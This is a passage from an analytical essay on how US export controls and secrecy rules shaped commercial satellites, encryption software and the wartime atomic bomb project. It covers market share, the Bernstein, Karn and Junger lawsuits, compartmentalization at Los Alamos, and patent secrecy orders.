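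European competition explains more of the fall in geosynchronous satellites. Alcatel and EADS, the parent of the satellite builder Astrium, entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, before the law. European governments also invested directly in their companies' commercial satellites, while American government money came through military and civil agency programs. Some buyers were never open to American offers, including the European operator Eutelsat, which had always bought from European companies.

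European policy and American export rules could also reinforce each other. The Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* reports that foreign governments sometimes set bidding deadlines they knew American companies could not meet while waiting for a license. A government could protect its own industry this way without a diplomatic dispute.

The market was also so small that a few orders could noticeably change the American share. In 2005 American companies built 9 of the 19 commercial geosynchronous satellites launched, or 47 percent. In 2006 they built 11 of 16, or 69 percent. If three of the 2006 buyers had chosen European builders, the American share would have been 50 percent. The American share of revenue rose even more, from 37 percent in 2005 to 75 percent in 2006, years before the government eased any rules. Whether the industry appears to have collapsed or boomed therefore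 depends on whether the count ends or begins in 2005.

### A fair comparison group

A better test would compare buyers affected by the rules with similar buyers who were not. An American operator buying an American satellite needed far fewer export licenses, if any. If American and foreign operators had switched to European builders at the same rate, the cause would have been price or quality. If only foreign operators had switched, the rules would be a more likely cause.

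Van Atta and colleagues list the purchases of 20 large operators, which allow a rough version of this test. Among American operators, DirecTV, EchoStar and XM bought only American satellites throughout, while PanAmSat ordered one from Alcatel. Several foreign operators that had used American builders later bought from both American and foreign ones, and SES Astra of Luxembourg still ordered from Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The pattern fits a modest effect of the rules, but also a general preference for builders close to home.

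Only Telesat, the Canadian operator, seems to have left American manufacturers for good. It had bought fifteen satellites from American companies before 1999 and then bought three in a row from Astrium, telling an American company, "We will not buy from US due to export controls." Sources disagree about Arabsat, an operator owned by Arab states. The Space Review reported that it had left Lockheed Martin, its traditional builder, for Astrium in 2003 because it feared delays. According to Van Atta and colleagues, Arabsat blamed the ITAR but had never bought an American satellite.

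The Space Review names lost orders for about 13 to 16 satellites: at least six Chinese orders, three to six contracts on which American companies did not bid, and four satellites that Arabsat, Telesat and Intelsat ordered from Astrium. At 17 launches a year, the market from 1999 to 2005 would have been about 120 satellites, so the lost orders would be 11 to 13 percent of it. Even if American companies would have won all of them, the rules would explain little more than a third of the fall from 83 to 50 percent.

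The same orders could, however, account for the whole 10-point fall in geosynchronous satellites. The rules probably caused less of the fall than that, since new European competitors would have taken some orders anyway and Arabsat may never have been a customer. The estimate is firmest for the Chinese orders. Before 1999, China bought its imported satellites mainly from American companies, but from then until early 2006 no Chinese operator bought one subject to American export rules.

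### Designing out American parts

The best-documented effect of the rules is on parts makers. Under the ITAR, the owner of a satellite containing even one American part on the Munitions List needed American permission each time it sent the satellite to another country, wherever the satellite was built. According to the Departments of Defense and State, no other country controlled foreign satellites in this way. The US government could therefore stop a European company that used a listed American valve from selling its satellite to a particular customer or launching it on a particular rocket.

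Alcatel responded by adopting a policy in 2002 of building communications satellites with no ITAR content. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* (2009) reports that the company launched the first one on a Chinese rocket in April 2005 and won two large Chinese contracts the same year. American rules kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets, whose operators were offering prices up to 40 percent below Western ones. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004, although the policy took effect only in 2002.

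EADS followed with an ITAR-free satellite motor, and the British companies Surrey and Marotta advertised ITAR-free equipment. After the European Space Agency studied the problem for a year, engineers redesigned a star tracker, a camera that a satellite uses to find its orientation, to use French components instead of American ones. Several European governments paid for a small communications satellite that customers could order with or without ITAR parts. The builders expected the ITAR-free version to cost more, which suggests some customers would pay extra to avoid American licensing.

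The loss to American suppliers is harder to measure. Van Atta and colleagues found that American component makers had sold little in Europe before 1999 and had since gained share elsewhere, though their data on parts were limited. In the 2007 survey, more than a third of companies said ITAR-free competitors had affected them.

### What companies reported losing

That survey, which the Air Force Research Laboratory used for its study, is the most direct evidence on lost business. The law required companies to answer, and the Commerce Department received replies from 202 of the 274 companies and business units it contacted. They reported losing $2.35 billion in sales because of ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006, an average of $588 million a year. The losses equaled about 1 percent of their total revenue, most of which came from American customers, and about a sixth of their foreign sales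 of roughly $14 billion.

Refusals explain little of the decline, since the State Department denied about 1 percent of applications. Companies mainly blamed delay. The average wait for a technical assistance agreement, which a company sometimes also needed to employ a foreign national, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The industry spent $49 million a year on compliance and lost about twelve times that amount in sales. But compliance costs equaled nearly 8 percent of foreign sales for small suppliers in 2006, compared with about 1 percent for the largest contractors.

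These estimates come from companies that wanted the rules changed, and the department that ran the survey would have regained control over satellites if Congress had agreed to change them. Executives may also prefer to blame a lost contract on licensing rather than on their price. But the figure leaves out opportunities that companies never pursued, and 16 percent of respondents said they had decided not to apply for licenses in the future.

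### The official reassessment

The Section 1248 report, which Congress requested in 2009 and received in April 2012, assessed the risk of taking satellites off the Munitions List. In it, the Departments of Defense and State concluded that communications satellites without classified components, less capable Earth-imaging satellites and most of their parts were not critical to national security. Foreign companies sold equivalents under lighter rules, so the ITAR put American companies at a disadvantage with "no noticeable benefit to national security".

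The departments also reported that in 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 applications to send satellite parts to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and another 4 percent with conditions, and it denied or returned 0.3 percent, or about six. The licensing system delayed nearly all of these sales without stopping them.

In the defense act for 2013, Congress returned power over satellite export controls to the president. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014), published that May, moved most commercial communications satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department's list on November 10. The Department of State kept control of crewed spacecraft with built-in propulsion, the sharper imaging satellites, and help with launching satellites and investigating launch failures. It rejected the argument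 that commercial use alone should exempt a satellite from the ITAR, even for satellites built by radio amateurs.

This was a large change for the French antenna engineer. Much of the work on an ordinary communications satellite now fell under the EAR, which had an exception for the 36 friendly countries, so the company could often share its drawings with him without a license. An Indian engineer in the same office still needed one, because India was not on the list. Satellite makers also still had a reason to avoid American parts wherever China was involved. A foreign satellite could normally contain up to 25 percent American content by value without needing American permission for export, but this allowance did not apply to China. Even one American connector made specially for satellites meant a license was required, and officials would presumably deny it.

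The government later loosened the rules further. According to New Space Economy, the Commerce Department widened its license exceptions for about 40 countries in late 2024, and the State Department moved more items off the Munitions List in August 2025, after a presidential order to review it. But the ban on sending American satellite parts to China was still in place in 2026.

### Whether share or hiring recovered

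Nobody appears to have counted market share the same way for the years after 2014. A rise would be hard to interpret anyway, because the American share had doubled between 2005 and 2006 without any change in the rules. A continued decline would not show that the rules were harmless either, because customers who have already paid to redesign a satellite have little reason to change it back. New Space Economy argues that European companies kept the suppliers they had developed to avoid American parts, so easier licensing could not return the lost business.

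Rockets, unlike satellites, stayed under the ITAR throughout, yet American rockets' share of the international commercial market also fell, from 40 percent in 1996–2000 to 20 percent in 2002–06. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed the drop mainly to price competition. SpaceX has since won a dominant share of commercial launches while the strict rules remained in place.

Employment figures are even less informative about foreign engineers. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the surveyed companies' space workforce grew by 22 percent between 2003 and 2006, and none of the companies blamed export controls for layoffs. Yet one of the largest contractors wrote, "After several experiences, we do not hire foreign nationals", and complained of a shortage of qualified Americans. Another hired foreign nationals only for rare skills it could not find in US citizens. The 2014 rule gave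 such employers less reason to exclude foreigners from commercial satellite work, but a company that also builds rockets or military satellites still has to keep them off those projects.

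## Cryptography: when publishing, teaching and hiring counted as exporting arms

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and cryptography is the study of how to do this and how to undo it. The State Department controlled almost all encryption as a weapon until December 1996, when President Clinton transferred control of everything not made for military use to the Commerce Department. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. Because a strong cipher may be a few pages of mathematics or a short program, rules meant for military equipment also affected what professors could publish, whom they could teach and which engineers a software company could put on a project.

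### Why ciphers were on the Munitions List

Until the 1970s, mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies used encryption. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the field largely belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Companies sold a little unclassified equipment, but the government kept the best methods secret. The Munitions List covered cryptographic software as well as machines.

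Getting an item off the list was hard. The Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Export Controls* explains that courts could not review the decision to list an item, and that the State Department did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. The NSA advised the department on how each export would affect national security.

The government argued that the controls protected its ability to eavesdrop. William Lowell, who ran the State Department's arms export office, wrote that if encryption products spread, the foreign governments and groups that American agencies spied on could more easily hide "information vital to national security interests". His examples were armies, ships and submarines, as well as terrorists and drug smugglers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit quoted his statement in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

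On this argument, the harm occurs when a foreign target uses a good cipher, no matter who invented it or how well known it is. Congress worried about satellites because Chinese engineers might learn something from American engineers. The NSA also had reason to worry about a cipher already in the textbooks, because someone could turn it into convenient software and sell it around the world.

Officials also treated much of the evidence as secret. In his 1996 order, Clinton determined that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing classified information. Outsiders therefore could not test the claim of harm. But a National Research Council committee concluded that year that the public could debate encryption policy adequately without classified information. Its chair was Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary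 of state, and its members came from law, intelligence and computer science.

### The NSA and university researchers

In the 1970s university mathematicians and engineers began to make discoveries in cryptography, a field the NSA was used to having to itself. One of the most important was public-key cryptography, in which each person has two related keys and publishes one of them, so that strangers can exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. Martin Hellman and other Stanford researchers planned to present work on it at a conference in the late 1970s. An NSA employee, acting unofficially, told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that the presentation could violate export law. The legal theory was that foreigners might be in the room or might read the paper afterwards. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and went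 ahead.

Around the same time, the NSA imposed a short-lived secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin. Such an order forbids an inventor to disclose an invention. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, an inventor of the widely used RSA public-key system, asked the National Science Foundation for a grant that would partly support work on cryptography. The NSA offered to take over funding all unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund the research.

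The two sides reached a compromise on publication. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group. The group proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. The procedure began in 1980 as a two-year experiment and was still running in 1996. The National Research Council reported that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that there appeared to have been "no long-term chilling effects on academic research".

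That judgment is good evidence about the review, which researchers could ignore, but weaker evidence about the export rules, which carried criminal penalties. The research council was also summarizing an earlier report by Susan Landau and colleagues, and a count of the NSA's requests would miss researchers who chose safer topics. Still, open research on cryptography grew quickly in the United States during these years, which would be surprising if the agency had frightened many people away.

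### Key lengths and spare keys

By the early 1990s the main dispute was over commercial software. A cipher's strength depends partly on the length of its key in bits, and each added bit doubles the time needed to try every key. The State Department generally allowed companies to export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits. Banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could sometimes get the Data Encryption Standard, a 56-bit cipher that the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified use.

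According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a 40-bit key was broken in 3.5 hours in January 1997. A 56-bit key would take 65,536 times as long, or about 26 years, on the same equipment. Within two years, a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers broke a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, but nobody had publicly broken a 128-bit key.

Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. But most companies did not want to build a separate, weaker version for export, so the export limits also affected what they sold in the United States. The Clinton administration hoped to use this effect to spread key recovery, a system in which a third party holds a spare key that the police or intelligence agencies can obtain with legal authority. It first tried the Clipper chip, announced in 1993 for encrypted telephones, with two government agencies holding the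 spare keys. Almost everyone who sent in comments opposed the chip, and industry refused to adopt it.

The Commerce Department's rules gave companies an incentive to build key recovery into their encryption products. The State Department removed non-military cryptography from the Munitions List on December 30, 1996, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put it under Commerce control the same day. The bureau, now called BIS, let companies export encryption of any key length if it had a recovery feature and an approved agent could hand over the keys within two hours of a government request. Companies could also export 56-bit products without the feature for two years if they submitted a plan for developing recoverable products and reported progress every six months. The bureau decided on other products case by case.

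In 1998 the administration stopped requiring these commitments for 56-bit products. It also allowed American companies to send encryption of any strength to most of their foreign subsidiaries.

### Whether showing code to a colleague was an export

Suppose a German cryptographer on a work visa joins an American software company, and a colleague wants to show them the source code of an unreleased encryption program. Before encryption export controls moved to the Commerce Department, whether this required an export license depended on how the rules classified the code.

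Junger's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (1996), filed by an Ohio law professor, quotes the ITAR's definition of an export at the time, which included both sending a defense article out of the country and disclosing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States. Showing encryption code to a foreigner in a California office was therefore an export if the code was technical data, but not obviously one if the State Department treated it as a defense article, like a cipher machine. The complaint argued that at least some cryptographic software was technical data, and that supplying it to a foreigner might also be a defense service. The Congressional Research Service also read the rules as covering the disclosure of encryption software to foreigners. A careful employer would have applied for a license.

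The Commerce rule was clearer. It generally counted releasing software to a foreign national in the United States as an export, but it made an exception for encryption software. Exporting encryption software had a separate definition, which the EAR still use, and which covers sending the software abroad or giving it to a foreign embassy or affiliate. From December 30, 1996, the German cryptographer could therefore read the code without a license.

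The exclusion covered encryption software but not encryption technology. Releasing the technology to a foreign employee still counted as an export and required a license for every country but Canada. A colleague could hand over the program but needed a license to explain the unpublished engineering behind it. Few employers could have separated the program from the engineering in an ordinary design meeting. Universities had less trouble, because published information and most academic research remained exempt as long as they were technology and not software.

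In its 1999 opinion, the Ninth Circuit read the encryption definition more broadly, as covering internet publication that would give access to a foreign national within the United States. It also assumed that the rules covered some conversations between Americans and foreigners in the country. The court was right about technology, but not about source code, because the text refers to people outside the United States and removes encryption software from the provision on domestic releases. Employers may still have been cautious, since the bureau had announced that a separate notice might change the rules on releases to foreign nationals.

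In other ways the rule was harsher on encryption than on ordinary software. A programmer who posted encryption source code on a website was exporting it, unless the site checked that every computer requesting the code was in the United States and made each user acknowledge the export rules. This applied even if the code was already public or came from fundamental research. A printed book containing the same code was exempt, but the bureau reserved the right to control print that a computer could easily scan.

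### Helping a foreign project

Commerce also kept a version of the ITAR's control on defense services. Section 744.9 of its rules prohibited any "U.S. person" from giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, with the intent of helping them develop or manufacture encryption abroad that would need a license if it were American. Anyone with permission to export a product to those foreigners could also help them with it. Teaching or discussing cryptography, for example in a university class with foreign students, did not by itself show the forbidden intent.

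"U.S. person" had an unusually broad meaning here, covering citizens and green-card holders wherever they lived, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. The German cryptographer was therefore a foreign national when receiving technology from an American colleague, but a U.S. person when giving advice to friends in Munich. The same restrictions on giving advice applied to an American programmer living in Munich.

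The prohibition on helping to develop foreign encryption products barred companies from getting around the export limits by hiring a team abroad, sending their own experts to train it and selling the result to the world. It also meant that an American who contributed to such a product could break the law without exporting any code.

### The rules of January 2000

The Clinton administration announced a much looser policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on January 14, 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to anyone except foreign governments, and retail products to governments too. The seven countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism remained off limits. Anyone publishing source code that others could use without paying a license fee only had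 to email the bureau the code's web address or a copy by the time of posting.

The bureau also let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States, including for developing new products, unless the employees were nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Chinese and Russian engineers could now work on strong encryption without individual licenses, while a Chinese engineer at a satellite company needed State Department authorization to see a controlled drawing. Foreign companies with American subsidiaries could apply for similar treatment.

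| | Before December 30, 1996 (ITAR) | December 1996 to January 2000 (EAR) | From January 14, 2000 (EAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing unpublished source code to a foreign colleague in the US | License needed if the code was technical data | No license | No license |
| Explaining unpublished encryption technology to that colleague | License | License, except for Canadians | No license for an American company's employees, except nationals of seven countries |
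| Posting encryption source code online | License | License, unless the site blocked foreign users | Notice to the bureau if the code was freely usable |
| Helping foreigners develop strong encryption abroad | License, as a defense service | License | No license for help with freely usable published code |

### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Three people sued over the rules in the 1990s, all arguing that computer code was speech. If it was, the license requirement might be a prior restraint, a demand for official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely accept.

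Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he invented a cipher called Snuffle. He wrote a paper about it, a program in C and instructions in English, and asked the State Department whether he could publish them. The department replied that he needed a license for all three. After he sued, it said the paper had been exempt all along.

In December 1996 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department that month, and in 1997 the same judge struck down the new rules as well. The Ninth Circuit agreed 2–1 in May 1999. It objected that officials could refuse a license for almost any reason, that no deadline applied once an application reached the president, and that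 no court could review the result. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a device for scrambling messages and that most people who exported it were not trying to express anything.

Bernstein's victory had little lasting legal force. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. After the rules changed in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the three judges. In February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code.

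Philip Karn had a narrower complaint, that the State Department had let him export a book containing encryption source code but not a diskette containing the same code. A federal court in Washington ruled against him in 1996. It held that the government was controlling the diskette because a machine could use it, regardless of the ideas it contained, and declined to question the president's judgment about foreign policy. Karn then applied to the Commerce Department for a license, which it refused. The court later ordered a hearing on whether the diskette was more useful than the printed page for building a working encryption system.

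Peter Junger's case is the most informative about nationality. Junger taught a course called Computers and the Law at Case Western Reserve University and had written a short encryption program for it in 1993. He asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the NSA whether the rules covered the program, but got no answer he could rely on. He then required students to certify that they were US citizens or permanent residents before enrolling. In 1994 he admitted some Canadians, believing that an exemption covered them.

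Junger also avoided discussing the program with foreign faculty members. In 1996 the dean asked for a copy of the course materials for a colleague in China, and Junger refused. Everything in them except his own program came from books, journals and the internet.

No official had told Junger to exclude anyone. He adopted the enrollment rule to protect himself, and it may have gone further than the law required. Under the ITAR's current definition of a foreign person, for example, a refugee without a green card could have attended. But the complaint may well have been right that he couldn't safely teach the class as he wanted, because students had to obtain and use encryption software, and the ITAR counted teaching a foreigner to use a defense article as a defense service.

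The move to Commerce largely solved this problem before any court ruled on it. Showing software to a foreign student in Cleveland was no longer an export, and teaching was not by itself illegal assistance. The remaining issue was Junger's wish to post encryption programs on his website. In July 1997 the bureau told him that four of his five programs needed licenses but that a printed textbook chapter containing code did not.

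In *Junger v. Daley* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio upheld the rules, partly because they did not cover academic discussion or printed code. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said that national security might still justify some regulation. It told the lower court to reconsider the case under the new rules.

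Cohn and Tien, who had both been Bernstein's lawyers, call Junger's suit a successful challenge in *Peter Junger, Digital Freedom Fighter*. The suit established that code can be speech, but the appeals court did not strike down the licensing system, and none of the three cases settled whether the government may keep foreign students out of a class.

The lawsuits may have helped bring about the change of policy, which the administration announced four months after Bernstein won his appeal. But companies were also lobbying hard, and 258 members of the House, more than half, had cosponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. The courts' influence is hard to separate from the industry's.

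### Where the work went

American companies that wanted strong encryption could buy it from foreigners, and *International Cryptography* (Schneier, 1999) lists several that did. Entegrity Solutions acquired COST, a Swedish maker of cryptographic software, and Cylink bought Algorithmic Research, another foreign firm. The Russian company ELVIS+ became part of the American firm TrustWorks. RSA Data Security bought the rights to a cryptographic product created in Australia.

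Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and a critic of the controls, told these stories to show that expertise was available abroad. He did not establish that the companies were trying to avoid American rules, and some may have just liked the products. But the rules did give them a reason to look abroad, because code written there without American help did not start out under American export control, while the same code written in California did. The ban on technical assistance also gave them a reason to keep their American engineers away from the work.

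The fullest count of foreign encryption products came from George Washington University in June 1999. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated a survey that an American security company had kept since 1993. They found most of their new entries by searching the web, but they also posted requests for information to online discussion groups, consulted trade magazines and buyers' guides, and wrote to people who might know of products.

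They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Japan's count had risen from 6 to 18 and Mexico's from 1 to 6. At least 167 products used a cipher stronger than the Data Encryption Standard. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

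Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study, and two of the five authors worked for an American security software company. The count is easy to check because the report lists the products, but its meaning is less certain. The survey did not measure sales, so a program with ten users counted as much as one with a million. Some of the growth may have come from better search engines, and some from the spread of the internet, which increased demand for encryption everywhere. The authors expected that the American list had also grown but did not update it, so the survey can't show that work was moving from the United States to other countries.

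The German company Brokat barely existed in 1994. It broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, according to a 1998 report by advisers to the Commerce Department, which Hoffman and colleagues quote. By 1998 Brokat had 250 employees and half the European market. Encryption made up a tenth or less of its revenue, because it had used this opening to sell other banking software. Some foreign sellers also told customers that American products were weak or came with red tape.

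The surveys counted companies and products. None recorded where cryptographers studied or worked, or how many foreigners American companies declined to hire because of the technology license. Schneier wrote that most researchers in the field were at universities outside the United States, but gave no count. His best evidence was the competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard, in which ten of the fifteen entries came from abroad. In October 2000 the US government chose Rijndael, a Belgian cipher. The competition shows how much talent there was abroad, but Belgium might have produced good cryptographers whatever the American rules were.

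### Whether the controls bought time

Defenders of the controls conceded that strong foreign encryption existed, as the product surveys had found, but said that few people used it and that the government could at least slow its spread. On this view, the controls had worked if data in ordinary software around the world stayed easy to read for a few more years.

There is some evidence for this. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarized by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose programs. If those companies left strong encryption out, most of the world probably went without it. The case of the German banks also fits, since they could not get strong encryption in the browsers their customers already had.

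The delay probably affected careless users most. A foreign army or a well-organized smuggling ring could buy one of the 167 strong products or download a free program. Companies and private citizens, who rarely choose software for its cipher, were more likely to use whatever came with their computers. Intelligence agencies learn from careless people, including officials and criminals, so the delay may still have been valuable, though only the agencies know how many messages they read because of it.

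The National Research Council's 1996 committee accepted part of the defenders' case. Although it thought that widespread use of cryptography was "inevitable in the long run" and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages, it recommended relaxing the export controls gradually, beginning with the Data Encryption Standard, rather than abolishing them. This advice makes sense only if the committee thought some delay was still worth having. It also regarded key recovery as unproven and advised the government not to promote it aggressively.

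In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group critical of the policy, forecast that keeping it would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The forecast included lost sales, slower growth in other industries and lost savings from the internet, which helps to explain the wide range. The government changed the policy before anyone could check the forecast. The delay in changing it also made Americans less secure, because they used the same weakened products as foreigners.

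Most of any delay the controls caused must have come from the limits on products. A company could not ship strong encryption software abroad even if every engineer who had worked on it was American. From December 1996 a foreign engineer in the United States could read encryption source code without a license, but the limits on exports continued for three more years. Requiring a license to share technology with foreign employees probably added little to the delay, since the same engineers could have found work with encryption companies in dozens of other countries.

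## Nuclear weapons work from 1942 to 1958: need-to-know and Restricted Data

The satellite and encryption rules mostly restricted people by nationality. In the wartime atomic bomb project, the US Army instead kept nearly everyone, American or foreign, from learning more than their job required. After the war, Congress also excluded other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped design the bomb. Nuclear work therefore allows a rough comparison between need-to-know and exclusion by nation.

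### What workers were told

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Its main sites were Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium; Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium; and Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. The civilian committees that ran uranium research had required compartmentalization since 1940, but mainly for research groups, and the Army extended it to almost everything.

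According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history, managers were to divide employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. The Army also split up blueprints so that a single set would reveal little, and ordered materials from several suppliers to hide what they were for.

Most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and they generally did not know exactly what their building made. A typical worker at Oak Ridge or Hanford was a laborer who did not know the purpose of the vast construction job. Officials gave staff at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, which used giant magnets to enrich uranium, a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and warned that they were sharing even this only to help staff do their jobs. Because security officers could not explain what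 the secrecy protected, they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to soldiers at the front.

Senior scientists worked under similar limits. In June 1943 Groves agreed with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory, on what information their laboratories could exchange. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded information about weapons, production reactors and the schedules of various developments. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

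### The exception at Los Alamos

Many of the scientists Oppenheimer recruited had seen compartmentalization in other war research and strongly opposed it. They expected problems that no one could assign to a specialist in advance, because physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve them together. Under a compromise between Oppenheimer and the Army, scientists could talk fairly freely inside the laboratory, and in return the Army isolated it on a remote mesa, fenced it and later censored the mail.

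The laboratory held a weekly colloquium for staff members, meaning employees with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Anyone who attended regularly would have a generally complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress, though speakers left out some figures and matters of mainly military interest. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's June 1943 memo on sharing information as an attempt at a compromise between the scientists' wishes and Groves's.

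According to the Nuclear Museum, the exception applied only to the top scientists and did not extend beyond the fence. Even most of the officers who ran the town and the Army post did not know what the laboratory was doing.

### Whether need-to-know slowed the bomb

Groves maintained that compartmentalization made the project faster as well as safer. He said that it improved efficiency "by making our people stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. This view makes more sense for the whole project than for a physics laboratory, since a pipefitter at Hanford probably did not work more slowly for not knowing about plutonium. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components.

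Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He argued that scientists were slow to realize that the country could make enough uranium 235, the isotope a bomb needs, because different groups held different parts of the answer. Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest opponents, and nobody can check his figure against a project run differently. The government had decided to build the uranium plants by the time Groves took over, so most of the delay Szilard described probably came earlier, and his complaint would apply mainly to the civilian committees' version of the policy.

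Even Los Alamos, the laboratory with the most freedom, lost a senior scientist over secrecy. The physicist Edward Condon left after a month, saying that the policy was like working "with three hands tied behind your back".

Los Alamos's attempts to plan are better evidence of delay under Groves. The laboratory had to know when the plants would deliver uranium and plutonium, but the estimates it received in the summer of 1943 were vague, incomplete and contradictory. Its governing board said it could not make a schedule and unnecessary delays would certainly follow. In November the Army agreed to let Oppenheimer visit Oak Ridge, and the situation improved when material began to arrive the next spring. The board did not estimate how much time the laboratory had lost.

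Groves also wanted speed. Staff could ask him for permission to share information that an agreement did not cover, and he told people to telephone him directly if anything threatened to delay the bomb by even a day. But scientists could only ask for information they knew existed, as Szilard pointed out. This also explains how Oak Ridge staff could store enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction.

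In September 1945, James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, gave perhaps the fairest judgment. He conceded that the Army had to be strict but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. The project still produced a working bomb within three years of Groves's appointment, so the lost time cannot have been crippling.

### Eleven thousand secret inventions

Wartime patents can be used to measure the effect of secrecy. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office suspend patent applications for as long as necessary and order applicants to keep their inventions secret. An inventor who disclosed one could lose the patent and, from 1941, face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and on November 30, 1945, lifted most of those still in force.

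In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross identified 8,475 of the affected applications in government archives. About three quarters of them had become patents by 1979. To measure whether other inventors had built on these patents, he counted later patents that cited them.

Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 was usually released within months. If secrecy discouraged later inventors, the earlier secret patents should have done worse than the later ones when each group was compared with open patents from the same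 year.

Gross found no detectable effect of this kind across all patents, but he did find one among inventors and companies without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main wartime research agency. He compared their secret patents with patents in the same field and year that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left open. Secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to receive a citation, while those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. This 12.9-point difference is sizable, since 86 percent of all patents in this group received at least one citation. The gap was largest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the secret one and faded later. Gross concludes that secrecy led to the loss of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

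Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Gross compared companies by the share of their wartime applications in a field that the government had made secret. A company with all its applications secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with almost none, after allowing for their patenting before the war. For companies without research contracts, the difference was about 40 points. By the late 1950s, both differences had shrunk to about 25 points. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents. However, small companies reacted most, and large ones would have found it easier to rely on trade secrets, so Gross thinks many companies cut back on research.

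Du Pont, which built and ran Hanford, had more secrecy orders than any other American chemical company. Gross searched its product catalogs for new chemical terms from patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about a tenth of those from patents that officials had not reviewed. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

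The policy seems to have kept the inventions out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents in 1945, when the government lifted the secrecy orders.

Gross's results are only indirect evidence about the bomb project, because he left out the Manhattan Project's own patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945, and because patent secrecy orders don't restrict who may work in a laboratory. Secrecy did less harm to contractors than to other companies. This may have been because contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, or because they had the government as a customer. If sharing was the reason, the result supports Oppenheimer's insistence on open discussion inside the laboratory.

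### Foreigners inside the project

The Manhattan Project was short of trained people, so its leaders weighed each person's security risk against what they could contribute rather than deciding by nationality. Security officers checked scientists who had recently come from abroad more thoroughly, especially those from areas under Axis control.

Many of the famous refugees, such as the German Hans Bethe and the Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, were already American citizens when Groves took over, so today's export rules would not have affected them. A strict nationality rule would have shut Enrico Fermi and Szilard out of the work in 1942. Fermi was an Italian citizen that December, when he led the team that achieved the first controlled chain reaction, and became an American in July 1944. Szilard became an American in March 1943.

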